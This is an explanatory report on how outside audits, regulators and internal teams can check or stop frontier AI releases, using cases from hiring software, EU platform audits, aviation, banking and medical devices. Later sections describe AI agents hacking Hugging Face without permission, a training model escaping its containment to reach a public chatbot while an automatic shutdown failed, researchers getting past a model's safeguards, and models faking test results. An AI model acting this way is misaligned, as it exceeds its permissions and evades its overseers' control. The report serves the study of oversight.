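The declaration has had less visible effect on the work itself. The policy's plans for this situation include recording critical development activity, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems, and doing more alignment testing. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the November filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

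Anthropic has a fairly good record of correcting its documents after METR criticises them. METR reviewed two versions of the company's sabotage risk report, one from 11 February and one that Anthropic supplied on 3 March, and expected the public text to follow the later one. In May, METR published a harsher review of a separate February report, in which Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence for this, partly because the sample was too small, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence supported it, and again expected Anthropic to revise the report.

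Anthropic repeatedly accepted criticism of its arguments in cases where METR agreed, on balance, that the risk was low. A review that found the risk unacceptable would be a much harder test. Anthropic also controls both the standard and the reports. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on an updated threshold for automated AI research.

### Why willing companies are a poor sample

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to admit METR, so we can't infer from their behaviour what a reluctant developer would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three of ten developers admit an outside auditor and act on 90% of the findings, while the other seven would act on only 20%. Anyone studying the published audits would see developers acting on 90% of findings. If all ten had the same number of findings, the average across them would be (3 × 90% + 7 × 20%) / 10 = 41%.

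A company can also choose what the auditor examines. A developer confident in its monitoring but worried about its training data might invite experts on monitoring. It could fix everything they found, but the audit would miss the larger problem in the training data.

METR also depends on developers for access to unreleased models, so it has some of the same reasons to be lenient as a verifier that wants its contract renewed. To its credit, it has been willing to publish unwelcome conclusions. But we can't infer from this how evaluators with less of a reputation would behave, or how a company would respond if an evaluator advised it to cancel a launch.

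Laws that require audits avoid part of this problem because they also cover companies that would rather not have one.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using software that scores or sorts job applicants unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates that they use the software.

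The auditor calculates a ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the group the tool selects most often. If software picks 30% of the women who apply and 50% of the men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. American officials often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer that posts a ratio of 0.6 to keep using the tool. The employer may still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law, which gives it a reason to avoid posting that number.

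In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested whether employers followed the rules on publication. Their 155 student investigators checked 391 employers, searching as a job applicant would. They found audit reports for 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates for 13 (3.3%).

The employers without posted audits may not have broken the law. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without a posted audit might use no such software, might believe that its recruiters make the real decision, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the researchers called "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most hiring software is fair by this measure, but employers with worse results may also have decided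 that the law didn't apply to them.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can impose penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

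The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in about two years. This is unsurprising, because applicants who never see a notice don't know that software rejected them. Those who suspected something could also have trouble reporting it. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, operators sent three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place.

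The city therefore required audits but had almost no way of finding out who had skipped them. Employers didn't have to send their audits to the department, so officials couldn't simply count the missing ones. The law may have led some software vendors to improve their tools before an audit, which a search of employers' websites would not detect. But it has done poorly at getting employers to respond publicly to evidence of bias.

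### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union designed a stronger system for large online platforms. The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether the company meets its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the risks from its recommendation algorithms.

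Under Article 37, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" explaining how it will carry out the recommendations. It may refuse a recommendation, but it must justify the refusal and describe any other steps it has taken to address the breach.

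The company sends both reports to the European Commission and a national regulator, and must publish them within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information from the public versions. The auditor can therefore demand a written answer but cannot order a repair.

The first reports became public in late 2024, and most platforms received a negative opinion. Under the Commission's detailed rules, a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative, so a platform could meet dozens of duties and still fail because of one. To judge whether a platform is dangerous, a reader has to look at the individual conclusions.

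Platforms responded as the Act requires. In their implementation reports, they mostly accept the recommendations and describe changes they have made or promised, but they dispute some findings, often because they disagree about what the law requires. The public can see the criticism and the reply together, which is more than New York achieved. But until the next annual audit, the public has to take a company's word that it will keep the promises in its report.

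We should also be careful about crediting audits for the Commission's actions. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failings in its advertising archive and in researchers' access to data, but it had opened its investigation in December 2023 and issued preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audit reports became public. The fine therefore doesn't show that audits led the Commission to the problem, though it does show that the Commission is willing to use its powers, which should make companies take auditors' warnings more seriously.

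These recommendations carry weight because the auditor is checking legal duties. A platform can reject its auditor's advice, but the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Act. Most recommendations to frontier AI developers have no comparable law behind them. If an auditor recommended a good practice that no law required, the developer could justify its refusal to the auditor and face no further consequence.

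The one-month deadline would also be too slow for some AI decisions. In the invented case of a model two weeks from launch, the developer could release it on schedule and explain two weeks later why it had ignored the gap in the model's handling of attachments. A duty to answer could affect the launch only if the developer had to answer before release.

### A second audit of face analysis

The clearest example of companies improving after an audit they did not have to obey is several years old. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The software made few mistakes with lighter-skinned men but often misclassified darker-skinned women.

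The researchers had no contract with these companies and no authority over them. They told the companies the results, then published the results with the companies' names. In 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error in first audit | Error in second audit |
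|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. All three then did better than Amazon and Kairos, whose error rates were about as high as the named companies' had been before the first audit.

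The comparison is incomplete because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in the first round. They might also have improved since 2017, from an even worse starting point, or the named companies might have been more capable all along. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if three companies had fixed the same embarrassing fault within months for unrelated reasons, so the audit seems very likely to have caused much of the improvement.

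The improvement was also narrow. The companies knew what kind of test they had failed and could collect more photographs of darker-skinned women. Doing better on that test doesn't show that the software worked well on poor-quality images, or that the police should use it. Being named also didn't persuade every company. Amazon responded to the second audit by publicly disputing its method.

### What went with action

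The cases differ in who could read the findings and who had to respond:

| Case | Could the public read the findings? | Did the company have to answer? | Did a regulator receive them? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI | A shorter account | No | Not as a requirement | OpenAI reported repairs and widened its monitoring |
| METR at Anthropic, on faster research | The conclusions, but not most of the key evidence | No | Not as a requirement | Anthropic later declared its threshold met, on other grounds |
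| New York City | Only if the employer posted them | No | No | Few employers posted audits |
| Digital Services Act | Yes, with redactions | Yes, within a month | Yes | Written replies, with changes made or promised |
| Face analysis | Yes, by company | No | No | Named companies cut their errors sharply |

Publicity seems to have worked best when someone other than the audited company controlled it. Buolamwini and her colleagues could publish their results without Microsoft's approval. New York's employers could keep a bad result off their websites by deciding that the law didn't apply to them. METR's position was in between, since it could publish its conclusions about Anthropic but not most of the evidence for them.

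It also helped that anyone could understand the face-analysis results. Customers can see that one product makes ten times as many mistakes as another without knowing how a neural network works. But few could judge whether 1.97 should count as "less than 2", and fewer still would switch chatbots because of it. Even when they matter more for safety, findings about how a company trains or monitors its models will probably lead to less customer pressure than findings about a product's errors.

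A duty to answer audit findings is valuable because it prevents a company from staying silent, and directors, journalists and courts can question a written refusal. But a company can still respond with a well-written excuse. The European system reduces this risk by requiring an audit every year and sending the company's reply to a regulator that can impose large fines.

A regulator makes little difference if it doesn't look for violations. New York had an agency with the power to impose penalties, but it missed nearly all the likely violations that the comptroller's staff found at the same companies. Requiring employers to file either their audits or a signed statement that they don't need one would have let officials see which employers had filed neither.

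We can't tell from five cases how much each condition contributed. The European audits combine all three, so we can't separate their effects. The fastest improvement came in the face-analysis case, which had publicity alone, but the companies in that case also had an easy repair available. It therefore doesn't show that publicity alone would make a developer give up a valuable launch.

The newer American arrangements have only some of these features. The White House accord sends an external auditor's findings to a committee of the board. Illinois will require a developer to publish a redacted report and give it to state officials, but not to answer each recommendation. Illinois could easily add that duty, so that a developer that rejected a serious finding would have to give its reasons to the attorney general. Legislators could also require it to do so before releasing the model.

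## Do those who hold the power to stop use it?

Officials and inspectors have often held strong powers over dangerous products without using them in time. Supporters of binding audits want somebody to have the power to stop an AI release, and they tend to assume that whoever holds it will use it when necessary. Without that power, an attorney general who reads a developer's reasons for ignoring its auditor can do little about them.

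### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best experimental evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The system was strict on paper. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its licence. The regulator could fine or close a factory that exceeded pollution limits.

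However, the factories chose and paid the auditors. Both sides told researchers that a factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than the measurements usually cost. The regulator assumed that the reports were wrong and hardly used them.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. A technical agency repeated some of each auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks, and auditors knew that any reading had a 20% chance of being checked. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

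Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new arrangement cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the factories in the experiment, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from hiring more honest people.

The factories' average emissions also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

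The regulator could already close factories in both groups of the experiment, so the result shows that an existing power deters people more when its holder receives reports it can believe. It doesn't show that the auditors should hold the power themselves.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so their experiment can't show whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat checks. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. Pollution is also easier to check than the judgements in an AI audit, so the method would best suit tests that anyone can rerun. A second firm could repeat a fifth of those tests without warning, at fairly low cost.

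### How much freedom an inspector needs

The same four economists later studied the regulator's own inspectors in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They doubled the inspection rate at some factories, choosing the targets of the extra visits at random. These factories complied only slightly more than the others. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors planned themselves, because the inspectors had a fair idea which factories those were. The economists estimated that inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the experimental results.

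Together the two studies suggest letting supervisors choose what to inspect while checking their reports closely. An AI supervisor with a fixed list of tests would waste much of its time on healthy parts of the company. But neither study gives much support for letting supervisors decide whether a serious fault should have consequences.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate much of the work of certifying an airliner to the manufacturer's employees. Engineers paid by Boeing checked designs on the FAA's behalf and could refuse to approve any that broke the rules. The FAA could take back the work or ground the aircraft.

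Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a false reading from a single sensor. A September 2020 report by the US House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, which the pilot considered catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

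The FAA was slow to use its power too. After the first crash, it estimated that without a repair, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It sent pilots instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and many others had already done so.

Since Congress changed the law in December 2020, the FAA has had to approve each new company employee who will act on its behalf, and a manager who interferes with their work breaks federal law. Boeing still pays its employees who do this work. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but could still punish these employees through their salaries and how it ranked them for layoffs.

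The FAA has become quicker to act. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, the agency grounded similar aircraft within a day, and later that month it stopped Boeing from increasing production. This may be due more to the memory of 2019 than to the new law.

### FINMA and Credit Suisse

FINMA, which supervises Swiss banks, was much more independent of Credit Suisse than Boeing's engineers were of Boeing. The Swiss government appoints its board, and the firms it supervises must pay fees to fund it. It also knew a lot about the bank's problems. It reported in December 2023 that it had carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022 and found 382 points that needed action, 113 of which it rated as high or critical risks. The bank still collapsed in March 2023, and UBS took it over in a rescue that the authorities arranged over a weekend.

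Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that FINMA used many of its powers but never the strongest one. The gap between its middling and strongest powers helps explain why. FINMA could order improvements and open enforcement proceedings, but it couldn't fine the bank. Its most drastic options were to take control of the bank or withdraw its licence. The law allowed a takeover only if there was good reason to fear for the bank's solvency or liquidity, and either step could have started a panic that spread to other countries.

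In December 2024, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that FINMA's interventions had been partly ineffective and criticised the agency for granting generous relief from capital requirements in 2017. FINMA had therefore weakened its own position at times. FINMA has asked for the power to impose fines and for rules that make named managers responsible for particular decisions, and in June 2025 the government proposed both.

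The case shows that an independent supervisor, with no stake in the company, may still hesitate to act if its only remaining step would itself cause a disaster. An AI regulator could face the same difficulty with a model that hospitals and banks rely on every day.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

The third failure involves a notified body, a type of private certifier that the EU's AI Act also uses. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants and hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system. PIP had approval to use medical silicone but secretly filled many implants with cheaper industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants.

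TÜV Rheinland could have visited without notice, had products tested and withdrawn its certificate. According to a February 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, it instead made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. A patient who sued argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. French officials discovered it in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

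TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it. The court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but that it had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence of a possible fault. This gave certifiers an incentive to look less closely, since they would then find less evidence that obliged them to act. French courts later disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that it had.

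EU rules for medical devices now require notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples. Manufacturers still choose and pay the notified body that certifies them. The required visits are also infrequent compared with the checks in Gujarat, where each reading had a one in five chance of being repeated.

Boeing's engineers had reason to fear speaking up, and FINMA knew about the problems but feared using its strongest remedy. TÜV Rheinland never looked where the fault was, so giving it more legal power would have made no difference.

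### When a government stopped a frontier model

Governments have forced AI developers to withdraw leading models. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, until it had added privacy notices and age checks. The American government went much further than Italy in June 2026.

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

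The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had got around the model's safeguards and used it to find flaws in software. Anthropic complied, but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that other public models could find the same flaws. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

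Officials had no general power to veto AI models, so they had to find another law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) considers the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis for the order. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain activities. The department had often used such letters for sales of chips to China, but never so broadly. The government didn't publish the order, and some people suspected it singled out Anthropic, which had already quarrelled with the Pentagon that year.

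Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group had more than 100 members. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

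This case shows that a government can be willing to stop a popular model, but it is weaker evidence that governments stop the right ones. If Anthropic's account is correct, the government withdrew a model from hundreds of millions of people over a fault that competing models shared. Anthropic has the most to gain from that account and is the source of much of it, although it reports that a testing centre in the Commerce Department agreed that its safeguards were very strong. The government had also helped to test those safeguards for weeks before the launch, when an objection would have caused far less disruption.

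Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, though it said this wasn't its preferred way to release models. Government experts tested the model further, and OpenAI scheduled the general launch for 9 July. A White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But Tom's Hardware relays claims that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called Sam Altman to warn him against releasing the model without approval.

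A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the government on this release since before the order against Anthropic, which suggests that the order did not prompt OpenAI's cooperation. The threat of a similar order may still have made a government request harder to refuse.

Outside auditors have not had the power to do anything similar. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that, as far as they could see, no leading AI company had described anyone outside the company who could stop anything. Company boards are harder to assess because the public could easily miss a case in which their power mattered. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, for example, but a director who asks for another month of testing may get it without a vote or an announcement.

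### The pauses OpenAI ordered for itself

OpenAI stopped some of its own work at least three times in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes the mildest case. Staff were trying out a model that could work on a task for a long time, and it misbehaved in ways earlier tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access to it, added new tests and closer monitoring, and restored limited access.

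The next pause came after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI had full power to stop the work during those two months but didn't know that it should.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons for the pause: the hack, and early evidence that the company's model Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Right after the hack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing that work to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended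 for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in August, while smaller runs continued to test the safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products continued.

The September pause was wider. On 20 September a research model that was supposed to work offline got past its restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's conditions for resuming, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to carry out more tests in which people try to break the system. The pause ended on 1 October.

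| | August announcement | September announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face hack and early evidence about Astra's abilities | A model in training reached the internet |
| Who decided | OpenAI, which named no individual | OpenAI |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and some other research | Training, evaluation and use of tools for the most capable models |
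| How long | Two weeks for that training, longer for the largest run and some Astra work | Until 1 October, 11 days after the incident |
| Condition for resuming | Stronger isolation and monitoring, and more evidence of alignment for the largest run | Confirmation of the repair, and more adversarial testing |

These pauses are evidence that developers can restrain themselves. OpenAI says its security work added great cost and delay to its research, and monitoring alone uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. But both of the larger pauses came after models had got out, when OpenAI had obvious reasons of its own to stop, not because an auditor had predicted harm.

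The September incident also revealed a more basic problem, which is that the training run continued even though everyone involved had the authority to stop it and presumably wanted to. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. In August, OpenAI had announced that it expected its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If that rule applied here, the run lasted about two hours too long.

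### Who selects, pays and dismisses

The cases here broadly support Raji and colleagues' warning about auditors chosen and paid by the company they audit, but FINMA is an exception.

| Who could have intervened | Who selected them | Who paid them | Who could remove them | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's engineers acting for the FAA | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing | They didn't pass on a known danger |
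| TÜV Rheinland | PIP | PIP | PIP, by changing certifier | It announced its visits and didn't test the implants |
| FINMA | The Swiss government | Supervised firms, through compulsory fees | The Swiss government | It acted often but avoided its strongest power |
| US Commerce Department | The president | Taxpayers | The president | It stopped two models within days of their release |
| OpenAI's safety, security and research teams | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | They stopped work after an incident |

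Who can dismiss a supervisor probably matters more than who pays them. A company that has to pay a fixed fee to a supervisor it can't remove has little influence over them, whereas a supervisor on a public salary may still be timid if the company can get them transferred. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. The pension question is useful because a supervisor who hopes to work for the company next year has a reason to please it now.

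Even the people at the top of an organisation can lose their jobs for using their power. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board. A director considering halting a model today would remember what happened to them, although they weren't trying to halt one.

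NASA requires more independence than most AI proposals do. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that software that could endanger astronauts has to pass checks by a separate team with its own managers and budget. Separate managers would have helped Boeing's engineers, whose bosses had a schedule to meet. AI companies could give their internal safety teams the same independence now, without waiting for a law.

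Companies can also supervise one another under a contract. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination. It could be strict because a bad bank endangered the rest. AI companies have a similar but weaker motive, since a disaster at one would probably bring tougher rules for all. But they would also gain from stopping a rival's launch, so they shouldn't judge each other's models directly.

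### Steps below a full stop

FINMA's experience suggests that people use a power more readily when they have other serious powers. Banking supervisors can start with a letter, then give an order, then restrict a product or block dividends. The FAA's limit on Boeing's production is a similar step, because it hurts the company without stranding passengers.

In the invented case of a model two weeks from launch, there are several options short of a veto. The company could disable attachments, admit only a few hundred known customers at first, or launch on time if it proved within a week that its second system catches attackers quickly. A cautious supervisor would find any of these easier to order than a cancelled launch.

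A partial restriction works only if the company can carry it out. The June order applied only to foreign nationals, but it became a full shutdown because Anthropic couldn't identify them. Companies should therefore build the tools for partial restrictions in advance, such as a switch for each feature and a reliable list of verified customers.

The disadvantage of small steps is that a supervisor can keep taking them forever. FINMA recorded hundreds of problems and never reached the last step. A deadline would help. If the company hasn't repaired the fault by then, the next restriction should take effect automatically unless the supervisor gives written reasons to delay it. The supervisor would then have to justify inaction, which is usually the easier choice. OpenAI's 30-minute rule similarly requires teams to pause unless they can show that the alert is false.

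### Rehearsing the stop

Stock exchanges decide in advance how far prices must fall before trading halts, so that nobody has to decide during a panic. American exchanges halted trading four times in March 2020 under such a rule. AI companies could set similar triggers, but the September incident shows that an automatic stop can fail when it is needed.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independently observed test. It could start with an unexpected planted alert, preferably at a weekend (20 September was a Sunday). The observer would record how long people took to notice it, who had to give permission, and when the model stopped. The test should sometimes include an executive who asks for the run to continue, because the staff's job includes resisting such pressure.

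A few successful drills are weak evidence that a stop will work. Ten successes in a row show with 95% confidence only that the stop fails less than about 26% of the time, and lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 straight successes. Running 59 drills is practical for a switch that stops one job in seconds, but not for a withdrawal that cuts off millions of customers. Companies would have to rehearse a withdrawal on a small share of users or on paper.

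### Why the number of stops is a poor score

The number of releases a supervisor stops is an ambiguous measure of how well the supervisor is doing. Suppose, with invented figures, that supervisors at two companies each review 100 releases. At the first company, ten releases are dangerous, and the supervisor stops eight of them. At the second, the engineers expect a strict review and fix most problems beforehand, so only one release is dangerous, and the supervisor stops it. The first supervisor stopped eight times as many releases, but two dangerous models reached the public from that company and none from the second.

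A regulator that rewarded supervisors for stopping work would also encourage them to block harmless work, and one that punished them for it would get more supervisors like TÜV Rheinland. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them, before any stop was necessary. This is a better measure, though a company could inflate it by proposing reckless plans and then withdrawing them. The Gujarat method is harder to manipulate. A second team checks a random sample of the cases the supervisor let through and counts how many the supervisor should have stopped.

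## At what stage, and in which organisation, the power has to sit

A supervisor who is willing and able to stop a release can still act too late, because developers' staff often use a new model well before the public does, and it can do harm in that time. The supervisor may also work in the wrong organisation. Many AI products combine one company's model with a second company's software and are used by a third company, so the people who discover a fault often can't repair it.

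### What a stop can still undo

| Stage | What a stop prevents | What it can't undo | Best evidence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a training run | Everything the run would produce | Spending on preparation | Tests of earlier models |
| During training | Further training on a faulty basis | Anything the model has done to systems it could reach | Tests of unfinished versions |
| Internal use | Further work by the model inside the company | Code and experiments that staff already rely on, and damage to outsiders | Activity logs and staff reports |
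| Release | Public access | Harm during development | Tests of the final version |
| Operation | Further harm from systems that somebody controls | Harm to users and others, and copies of published models | Real incidents |

The evidence about a model improves at each stage, but less can be undone. Before a training run there is no model to test, so a supervisor who refused to allow the run would have to rely on forecasts, which the developer could reasonably call guesses. A rule would be easier to defend if it covered things people can already check at that point, such as whether the containment works and whether the developer has dealt with serious findings about its previous model.

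Once training has started, engineers who know when a fault entered can return to a version of the model saved before it and lose only the work since then. Bodkin and colleagues point out that flaws in AI-written research can end up inside a trained model, where they may be undetectable and where repairing them means training again. A mistake that an engineer could correct in an afternoon before training might take months of computing to fix afterwards.

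Rules that apply only at release don't cover internal use. Developers have used models such as Mythos and GPT-6 Astra internally before releasing them, and Bodkin and colleagues note that recent high-profile incidents involved models that weren't public. Internal use also affects later models, because developers use their current AI to write code and run experiments for the next one. If a check at release reveals that a model has been faking test results, the developer can cancel the launch but still has to work out which recent experiments it can trust.

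A check at release can't be the only one, but it is still worth having. Release exposes the model to many more people, some of whom will try to misuse it, and nobody can test the model completely until the final version exists.

### Eight weeks from the first sign to understanding

The hack of Hugging Face shows how long a developer can take to understand what its staff have already seen. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an OpenAI team noticed in late May that AI agents were accessing the internet without permission and using an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity that responders traced to the board. The staff on call decided to let the evaluation continue.

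*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the later dates. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed an attack by autonomous agents, and OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had also affected OpenAI. On 19 July OpenAI linked an intrusion into its own systems to its cybersecurity tests. On 20 July it realised that its agents had also attacked Hugging Face.

The full explanation came about eight weeks after the first sign and 23 days after the alert. A check at release would have made no difference, because the main attacker was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

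The decision of 27 June is the most relevant to where the power should sit. The people on call could act fastest, but they may not have known what another team had seen a month earlier. A sensible arrangement would let the people nearest the system pause work briefly on their own, but require the agreement of someone who sees reports from the whole company before it resumes.

### Time to build and time to check

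Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish two numbers for each new generation of model, so that outsiders can see whether checking is keeping up with building. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review. An independent body defines the review before it starts, and the review covers what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained. An outside supervisor would eventually measure both times, because a developer could start timing the build late or stop timing the review early.

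Their main worry is what they call review debt, which a developer builds up when it trains or deploys a new generation before anyone has adequately assessed the important uncertainties and incidents from the previous one.

To see how the debt grows, suppose that each generation takes four months to build and six to check. The developer starts each generation as soon as the last one is ready, and there is one review team.

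| Generation | Ready for release | Review ends | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 4 | Month 10 | 6 months |
| 2 | Month 8 | Month 16 | 8 months |
| 3 | Month 12 | Month 22 | 10 months |
| 6 | Month 24 | Month 40 | 16 months |

If building takes *b* months and checking takes a longer time *c*, the delay for generation *k* is

c + (k − 1)(c − b)

A second review team would stop the delay from growing, since each team would get a new model every eight months and need only six to check it. But the review of generation 1 would still end in month 10, two months after the developer had started training generation 3. Hiring more reviewers doesn't guarantee that their findings arrive in time to affect the next model.

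For that, the developer needs a rule stating what it must finish before the next step. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish such a rule in advance. It might require the developer to run particular tests, review every serious incident, and either resolve each known uncertainty or explicitly accept it. A developer could adopt the rule on its own, and a later contract with the supervisor would make it binding.

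They also warn that neither number measures safety. A review's length doesn't determine its quality, and checking need not, in principle, take less time than building. A developer could halve its time to check by asking fewer questions. The numbers are therefore more useful for spotting a change within one company than for ranking companies.

### What the law requires before release

State laws in the United States do cover internal use, but mainly by requiring reports. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that large frontier developers must send the Illinois emergency management agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every quarter unless the developer and the agency agree on another schedule. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model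 will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or loss of control.

California has required similar summaries since January 2026. Its law also makes large developers describe how they review risks before using a frontier model extensively inside the company. None of this lets officials stop internal use.

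Quarterly summaries can easily arrive too late. At OpenAI, less than a quarter passed between the first sign in May and the explanation in July. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents are much shorter, but a developer can't report an incident it hasn't recognised.

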